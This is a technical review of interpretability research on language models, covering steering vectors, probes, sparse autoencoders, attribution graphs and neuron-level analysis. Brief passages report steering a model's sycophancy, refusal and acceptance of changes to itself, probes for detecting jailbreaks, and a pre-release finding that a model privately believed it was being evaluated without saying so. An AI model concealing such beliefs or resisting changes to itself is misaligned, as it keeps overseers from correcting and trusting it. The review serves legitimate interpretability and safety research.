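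Researchers could run a comparable test on InceptionV1 by showing it a photograph of a curve and changing the block's value to that of a curve at another angle, while leaving the other activations unchanged. If later layers use the block as Fel and colleagues propose, the circle and spiral units in those layers should respond as if the curve had been rotated, including to angles that no single unit prefers. Removing only the second and third modes would show whether the network relies on them to distinguish nearby angles.

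## Probes and steering vectors in transformer residual streams

Researchers routinely add a direction to a language model's activations and observe how its output changes. They find these directions in much the same way as concept activation vectors, so the tests on image classifiers give some idea of what could go wrong. Nobody has yet reported a similar intervention that turns InceptionV1's curve block to a new angle.

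### From a derivative to a step

A linear probe computes w · a + b, where a is the residual stream's vector for one token. Training adjusts w until the result separates texts that have a property from texts that don't, so w is a CAV. It usually has far fewer weights than a CAV from a convolutional network (4,096 for a 4,096-dimensional stream) because it has no separate weights for each position in an image. Instead, the researcher has to choose which token's vector to use.

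TCAV's sensitivity is the rate at which a score h would change if the activations began to move along a direction v. Steering actually moves them, by a step of size α:

```
effect  =  h(a + αv) - h(a)
```

When α is small, the effect is roughly α times the sensitivity, but this approximation can fail for larger steps. For example, if the score is ReLU(z − 1), where z is the activation along v and currently equals 0, the sensitivity is 0, but a step of 3 raises the score to 2.

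### Contrastive activation addition

A popular steering method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They wanted vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They used questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which matches the behaviour. The model reads each question twice, once followed by the matching letter and once by the other letter. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the two letters:

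```
v  =  average over all questions of
      [ a(question, matching letter) - a(question, other letter) ]

steered a  =  a + λv
```

Panickssery's team adds λv at one layer to every token after the user's prompt. A positive λ encourages the behaviour and a negative one discourages it. Because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, v is the same kind of vector that Pahde and colleagues recommended for CAVs.

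For four of the seven behaviours, this is the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the matching answer on 50 new questions:

| Behaviour | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The vectors also worked on open-ended questions. When a user proposed eating only dessert, the 7B model agreed enthusiastically if the sycophancy vector was added and objected politely if it was subtracted. The effect varied by behaviour. GPT-4 rated the 7B model on a ten-point scale, and the average rating for preferring immediate rewards rose from 1.65 to 4.38, while the average for refusal stayed at 4.62.

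Work on image classifiers gave little reason to expect such coherent results, since a large step in activation space may produce activations that no real input would. Panickssery's team found that larger multipliers reduced text quality, but a range of smaller ones was useful. The closest precedent is GAN dissection, where switching on door units added a door that suited the building. Language models are also generators, and their later layers may likewise fit an added concept to its context.

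Steering could reduce the 13B model's performance on general knowledge by more than Panickssery and colleagues suggest when they call the effect minimal. On a test with two options per question, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Random guessing would score 0.5, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin above chance.

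Later work has had similar success with newer models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B towards "unknown" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering raised the share replaced with an admission of ignorance by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random direction. It hardly changed wrong answers that the models repeated consistently. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, cites Anthropic research that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, and showed that these directions affect its behaviour.

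### Averages that hide opposite effects

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They scaled each steering vector by seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5, and at each multiplier subtracted the score of the non-matching answer from that of the matching one. They then fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

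On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, which an average can obscure. If six of ten questions have a slope of 2 and the other four have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, which looks like a success. The fraction of positive slopes is only 0.6. This fraction is essentially a TCAV score with a real step in place of the derivative, and random directions would average about 0.5. By TCAV's standard, then, some of these vectors barely represent their concept.

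Steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model. The two models' results had a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets, although the models differ in size, design and training data. Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, which were absent when the vectors were learned. Vectors that had worked well without the instructions usually still did, with a correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a drawback because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

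Other steering methods have had similar trouble. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models, and many models showed no improvement. It did not test CAA, so its results provide little direct evidence about that method.

### The choice of examples

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CAVs for the same concept can be almost perpendicular if they come from different photographs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) ran a comparable test on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 of the datasets on which Tan's team had found mixed results. Braun learned vectors from seven types of prompt for each behaviour. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well, and if steering worked well on a dataset with one prompt type, it tended to work well with the others.

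Two vectors can differ greatly and still have the same effect if they match in the components that later layers use. For example, (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.04, but adding either one has the same effect if later layers use only the first component. Low cosine similarity between two CAVs or two steering vectors is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that their effects differ.

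The agreement among the examples is more informative. Each question gives its own difference between two activations, and Braun found that steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the matching and non-matching activations were well separated along the vector. A difference in measurement may explain why *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours. It measured the distance between the two averages, while Braun's measure also accounts for how widely the activations spread around them. Two groups with distant averages can still overlap if their activations are widely spread.

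Steering vectors from different datasets are sometimes closely aligned. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors for the same cue in Gemma 3 12B. The vectors from two sets of exam questions were aligned, but the vector from a third set was not. The third vector also came from an earlier layer, so either the examples or the layer could explain the difference.

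### Correlated concepts

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues gave an early warning, based on an experiment with coloured bars, that correlated concepts can mislead TCAV. The warning applies to language too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a difference of means can pick up topic, writing style or length unless the examples are balanced for them.

CAA has an obvious correlate of this kind in the answer letters. If A were always the matching answer, the vector would partly mean "say A". Tan and colleagues therefore matched A and B equally often, which should cancel any constant effect of the letter:

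```
matching answer is A:   difference  =  concept + letter
matching answer is B:   difference  =  concept - letter
average                             =  concept
```

Even with balanced examples, the models were much easier to steer on some datasets when the matching answer was A, and on others when it was B. Many were also easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode such accidental features instead of the behaviour. Balancing would have cancelled a constant letter effect, so it is also possible that the vector does encode the behaviour but the model responds to it differently depending on the letter.

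Steering a model towards one goal can also change its other behaviours. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three models and measured the side effects on 18 datasets. Steering against hallucination changed how often models agreed with left-leaning or right-leaning opinions. Steering to keep answers consistent with a supplied text moved Gemma 2 2B to the left and Llama 3.1 8B to the right. Reasoning scores changed by less than two percentage points on average.

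Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a cause but did not test it. Under superposition, moving along one direction also changes every feature whose direction overlaps with it. Correlations in the examples could produce the same pattern, and it could also appear if the model's opinions really depend on how cautious it is.

### Comparing directions across layers

In image classifiers, Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for the same concept can disagree between layers. In a transformer, there is a theoretical reason to expect more agreement. Each layer adds its output g(a) to the stream, so a vector v added before the layer is still there after it:

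```
without v:   a + g(a)
with v:      a + v + g(a + v)
```

If the layer doesn't respond to v, then g(a + v) = g(a), so the stream afterwards differs by exactly v and the same vector can be used before and after the layer. But steering works only if some layer does respond to v, and from that layer on the difference is no longer just v.

Measurements show that a concept's direction changes with depth. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors for the same behaviour became less similar the further apart their layers were, though similarity fell more slowly in the second half of the model. They reported this in 2023, before Nicolson's results for CAVs, so the image research did not predict it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that, in four newer models, steering directions had a similarity of about 0.5 at two layers apart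 and barely above chance at eight. The direction for a risk-taking persona was an exception, with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers apart.

A steering vector can often work in a layer other than the one it came from. Panickssery's team added vectors from layer 13 at other layers. The vectors still worked, sometimes better at earlier layers than at layer 13, but their effect dropped steeply around layer 17. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) similarly reports that a sparse autoencoder direction from layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B had a comparable effect when added in earlier layers.

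Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the vector is a general representation of the behaviour, not specific to one layer. The shared stream offers a simpler explanation, since a vector added at layer 10 may pass through the next layers largely unchanged and take effect at layer 13, even if layer 10 represents the behaviour along another direction. This would also explain why the vector transfers better to earlier layers than to much later ones, which come after the layers that use it. The experiments therefore support the idea that the stream carries directions forward, but not that a direction means the same thing at every depth.

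Similar results can also come from different mechanisms. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve reasoning did about equally well at different layers. But the last layer's vector changed the final activations in a largely different direction from the others, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.21.

### Detecting a concept and changing behaviour

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of detection and steering, testing both on 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most methods learned from 144 short texts per concept. The detection score is AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model separately rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that is fluent and on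 topic but lacks the concept gets 0.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the 144 texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

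Probes and differences of means detected concepts equally well, but the probes steered less than half as well. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. A direction's accuracy as a detector is therefore a poor guide to how well it steers. This may be partly because detection was easy here, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

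None of the methods that add a direction worked as well as asking for the concept in the prompt. The SAE results may understate how well SAEs can steer, because Wu's team relied on automatic labels that often describe single words. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled examples to help select and label features, and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method.

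Sadeghi and Becker studied the gap between probes and differences of means more closely, by testing a whole range of directions between them:

```
w  =  (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (difference of means), scaled to length 1

Σ = covariance of the activations within each group
λ = setting that determines how much Σ matters
```

Raising λ changes the direction in the same way as adding independent noise did in the earlier example with two activations. It turns w from (1, −1), which cancels the shared noise, towards (1, 0), the difference of means.

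Sadeghi and Becker compared how strongly different directions steered a model when each changed its predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In all three models, the best directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment had a λ close to the average variance within the groups. The best directions for steering had a λ about 10 to 316 times that variance, which puts them much closer to the difference of means. In a wider test, the best λ was higher for steering than for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

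How well a probe's direction worked for steering depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. The intermediate direction's advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

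Kindermans and colleagues had warned in 2017 of this gap between the best detector and the concept's own direction, which makes it the clearest case of a predicted limit. In some models, the two directions are hardly related. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared probes for values with steering directions for the same values in Llama 3.1 8B. All 12 cosine similarities were between 0.01 and 0.09, no higher than chance.

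Probes can still be useful for steering. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a direction based on a probe changed how often the model OLMo wrote about social events. At one steering strength, adding the direction made the rate 24 percentage points higher than with a random direction, and subtracting it made the rate 18 points lower than with a random direction. The random direction itself lowered the rate by nearly 7 points compared with no steering. Steering tests therefore need random directions for comparison, just as TCAV needs random CAVs.

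### Information that the output doesn't use

Even with a better direction, steering may not be able to exploit the information in a layer. In Gemma 2 2B, Billa found that a trained probe could identify the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. Billa was already steering with differences of means, which give a better direction than the probe's.

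Billa applied the model's final weights to activations in the middle of the model to see which word it would produce if it stopped there. Billa could use this to predict the layers where steering would work. For facts and simple sequences, the right word appeared only in the last third of the layers, and steering worked only in layers where that word appeared. Steering from London towards Paris at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, but the same method had no effect at layer 13.

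Across 24 pairs of answers in five models, the accuracy of this early readout at its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Concepts that never appear in the readout and never steer partly inflate this figure. The test was also limited to single-token answers. Panickssery's vectors for broader behaviours worked best in the middle layers, so Billa's rule for choosing a layer may not apply to them.

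### Do these limits come from image networks?

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a linear probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. Suppose each text has one feature for the concept and one for something else:

| Example | Concept present | Concept feature | Other feature |
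|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Easy | yes | 3 | −1 |
| Hard | no | −1 | −1 |
| Easy | no | −3 | 1 |

A classifier that uses only the concept feature gets all four examples right, and the nearest are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. With equal weights on both features, all four are at a distance of 1.41. Many classifiers are trained to maximize the distance to the nearest examples, so they would give the other feature equal weight. That feature has no overall correlation with the concept and just happens to match it in the hard examples.

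The difference of means avoids this error. The examples with the concept have a mean of (2, 0) and the others have a mean of (−2, 0), so the difference lies entirely along the concept feature. But if the hard examples were three times as common as the easy ones, the means would be (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and the difference, (3, 1), would include some of the other feature.

The proof requires only a fixed set of activations, so it applies to both images and text. Kumar and colleagues confirmed its consequences on language data by using probes to remove a concept from a model's activations. The more strongly the concept correlated with the model's task, the more useful information they removed along with it, until the model did no better than chance. Any direction learned from examples therefore risks absorbing correlated concepts and depending on which examples the researcher chose.

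The other two limits come from how deep networks compute. Directions change between layers because each layer transforms the activations, and a layer can hold information that never affects the output. Both limits would remain even if a researcher had perfectly balanced examples and knew the concept's exact direction in one layer. Researchers can therefore expect them in both image and text models, although the residual stream may make directions change less between layers.

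## Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing in transformers

Steering changes what a language model writes but doesn't explain how the model arrives at it. Olah's team had explained small parts of InceptionV1 by reading the weights between units whose meanings they already knew. To do the same in a transformer, researchers needed parts with clear meanings. The obvious candidates were the neurons of the MLP layers and the coordinates of the residual stream.

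### Neurons and coordinates

The first attempts to interpret MLP neurons went badly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two results from 2023. At Anthropic, a rater scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form a guess. Cammarata also started a project at OpenAI that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

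Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had already warned about the stream's coordinates in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from 2018, and recorded 768 numbers from its last layer for each sentence. They call these numbers neurons, but the numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. The sentences that most strongly activated coordinate 221 differed between collections. Those from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels showed someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

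Pairs of annotators then looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random:

| Set of ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

A coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. Szegedy's group had reported in 2013 that the top images for random directions look as coherent as those for units. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same result and added counts and a control. They attribute it partly to the layout of the activation space, where each collection occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, but they come from a different cluster in each collection.

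Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of coordinate-word pairs within one collection, and for 1.9% in all four. The rates expected by chance are 1.7% in one collection and far less than one in a million in all four. A label based on top activations may therefore be right, but testing it on one collection isn't enough to establish that.

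In BERT, the stream's coordinates looked no more meaningful than random directions, as they should if its axes are arbitrary. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues showed that training does make the axes unusual. They measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the values' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If features lie along random directions, a token's values should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Outliers raise kurtosis, so 99 values of 1 or −1 and a single value of 20 have a kurtosis above 60. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3.

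To find the cause, they changed the model's normalisation step so that it no longer depended on the axes, but the extreme values remained. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The extreme values disappeared from the stream, and the model performed just as well. This left Adam, the usual optimizer, as the most likely cause, because it scales the update to each weight separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation and reports that a small model trained with a simpler optimizer had no privileged basis. The stream's axes are therefore special in practice, but only as a by-product of training, so there is little reason to look for concepts along them.

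*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives two reasons to learn new directions: neurons are often polysemantic, and features in the residual stream have little reason to line up with its coordinates. Early results were encouraging. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the median SAE feature scored 12 out of 14 for interpretability, compared with 0 for the median neuron.

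### Millions of features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. When the researchers held the activation of a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered individual neurons.

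Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But the SAEs missed many of the model's concepts. The model could name every London borough, while the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Roughly 65% of that SAE's features never became active, so making an SAE larger is an inefficient way to capture the missing concepts.

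The unexplained variance may also matter more than its size suggests. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a model with one layer's activations replaced by an SAE's version would usually predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits requires SAEs in several layers at once, which could worsen the predictions further. Leo Gao, who had trained large SAEs at OpenAI, largely agreed but also wanted to judge SAEs by how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it is difficult to convert such losses into computing power and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

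### Attribution graphs

A list of features in one layer doesn't show how the model computes anything. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore traced how features affect one another while Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a particular prompt. The study used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Its version had 30 million features across the model's layers.

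Each feature reads from the residual stream and writes a direction back to it. The method keeps the attention patterns from the original run fixed, so the effect of one feature on a later one becomes a simple product. With invented numbers and no layers in between:

```
activation of the "Dallas" feature      2
direction it writes                     (0.6, 0.8)
weights with which "Texas" reads        (1, 0.5)

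contribution  =  2 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5)  =  2
```

If the "Texas" feature receives a total input of 2.5 and 2.0 of it comes from "Dallas", then "Dallas" supplies 80%. An attribution graph shows the largest of these contributions between the prompt and the answer. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento". This intervention is stronger evidence than the graph because the model might not have given that answer.

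The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from those successes. *Zoom In* reported no success rate for InceptionV1. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of a smaller model with transcoders. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. For each graph, they added back what the transcoders missed as "error nodes", which have no interpretation.

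An attribution graph is also less general than the curve circuit, because it describes a single prompt, whereas the weights between curve detectors are the same for every image. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph can't show why the model moved information from one word to another.

### Comparisons with ordinary probes

If SAEs find the model's own concepts, classifiers built from their features should work well, especially when examples are scarce or misleading. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets. They compared probes on SAE features with ordinary classifiers on the raw activations, and repeated the comparison with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data.

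SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but that helps only if the analyst can tell in advance when to use them. Kantamneni's team therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Including SAE probes brought no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed good at exposing mislabelled data and accidental correlations, but simple methods without SAEs could expose them too.

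Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds of jailbreaks absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples, and a probe using about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse on the new kinds. SAEs trained on conversations closed about half the gap. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded useful information.

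This is the problem of partial coverage again. The result also resembles Net2Vec's, where learned combinations of units usually beat the best single unit. An SAE offers many more features than a layer has units, but a direction trained for the task still does better, as it did for steering in AxBench.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. This is a fair defence of SAEs as a way to generate hypotheses, but it doesn't address the information SAEs lose, because a concept missing from the SAE can't be discovered with it.

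### Random networks and repeated runs

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, ran a control that most SAE studies had lacked. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Another language model labelled each feature based on text that activated it, then used the label to predict which other text would activate the feature. These predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

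A random network has learned nothing, but it still tends to give the same word similar activations. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "Paris", and the label "the word Paris" will predict well when that feature activates. Heap and colleagues found that features in trained models responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests they were more abstract. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence against the score. It doesn't undermine the Golden Gate Bridge or Texas interventions, because their coherent effects on the output depended on what the model had learned.

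Researchers had good reason to run this control earlier, because the limit it tests for was documented before anyone applied SAEs to transformers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps hardly change when the network's weights are randomised, and proposed randomisation as a routine test. TCAV had used random images as a comparison since 2017.

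Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random initialization. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty shared more features across runs than TopK SAEs did. They conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

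Curved structures could account for some of the disagreement, as Bhalla and colleagues suggest. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve, which its sparse features divide into overlapping ranges. Two SAEs could divide this curve differently and both be accurate. But nobody has measured how much of the missing 70% comes from curves, and rare concepts captured in one run but not another could also contribute.

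### A return to neurons

These problems led some researchers back to MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place. They used the MLP layer's output to the residual stream, where a final set of weights has already mixed the neurons together and the axes have no special role.

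Arora's team tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must be "have" and not "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, fixed all the others at their average activation and measured how much of the model's preference remained:

```
                 preference with the circuit - preference with everything fixed
faithfulness  =  ---------------------------------------------------------------
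                 preference of full model - preference with everything fixed
```

Measuring neurons before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating effects, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful, and holding those neurons fixed removed nearly all of the preference. The circuit was as small as one made of SAE features and didn't require training a second network. The team also found neurons for the step from a city to its state, as in the Dallas example, and could change the answer by steering them. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, and the neurons in a small circuit can still have several meanings.

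Cammarata makes a much broader claim in an informal essay from October 2026. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand 2% to 4%. On his account, many neurons that look polysemantic have spread from one meaning to a neighbouring one. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

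The essay also disputes *Zoom In*'s example of superposition, the car feature in InceptionV1. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah, now says that no later unit recovers the car feature from the dog units, and that this was the only example he ever saw. He retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. After retraining, 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. If he is right, the theory of superposition still holds for toy networks but has lost its best-known example from a real vision network. The percentages are weaker evidence, because Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what is accepted as a single job for a unit.

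*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study co-authored by Cammarata, reports more measurable results. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, compared with random text.

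That accuracy is less impressive for rare neurons. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and its description is wrong 5% of the time both when the neuron is active and when it isn't. The description will then produce about 50 false alarms for each correct detection. The monarch butterfly unit that Gale's team studied in AlexNet had a similar problem. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

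inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Within each of four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Gemma 3 | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, 270 million weights | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
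| Largest, 27 billion weights | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

This leaves open whether each neuron has a clear meaning. Even if each one does, nobody could examine 286,000 neurons by hand for every token, so a full account of a large model would need automated analysis.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author. It adds "John" in both cases, though it seems polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They list the BERT illusion among the reasons researchers had abandoned neurons, but it was a weak reason to abandon MLP neurons, because Bolukbasi's team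 had studied coordinates of the residual stream instead.

Neurons have some of the same weaknesses as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they steer about as well as trained methods. Neurons may also leave the residual stream unexplained. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the stream to store extra features in overlapping directions because it has more need for compression, but does not expect this of MLP neurons. If so, SAEs would still be useful in the stream even if they are unnecessary for MLP neurons.

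### Changed priorities

The two best-known corporate interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, announced this change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from specific safety problems, uses whichever method works best, and measures progress on tasks with testable results. It had already given SAEs lower priority after getting negative results with them.

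A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, which has proven difficult. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may no longer reveal what they are doing. Another is that investigators need to find out why models have misbehaved, for example in recent security incidents.

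SAE research continues on a smaller scale. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes SAEs trained on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. But much of the newer work translates activations directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

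This avoids a fixed list of features and can express a complicated idea in a sentence. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the model that writes the text may add plausible details of its own, much as a generative model can when it makes images. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
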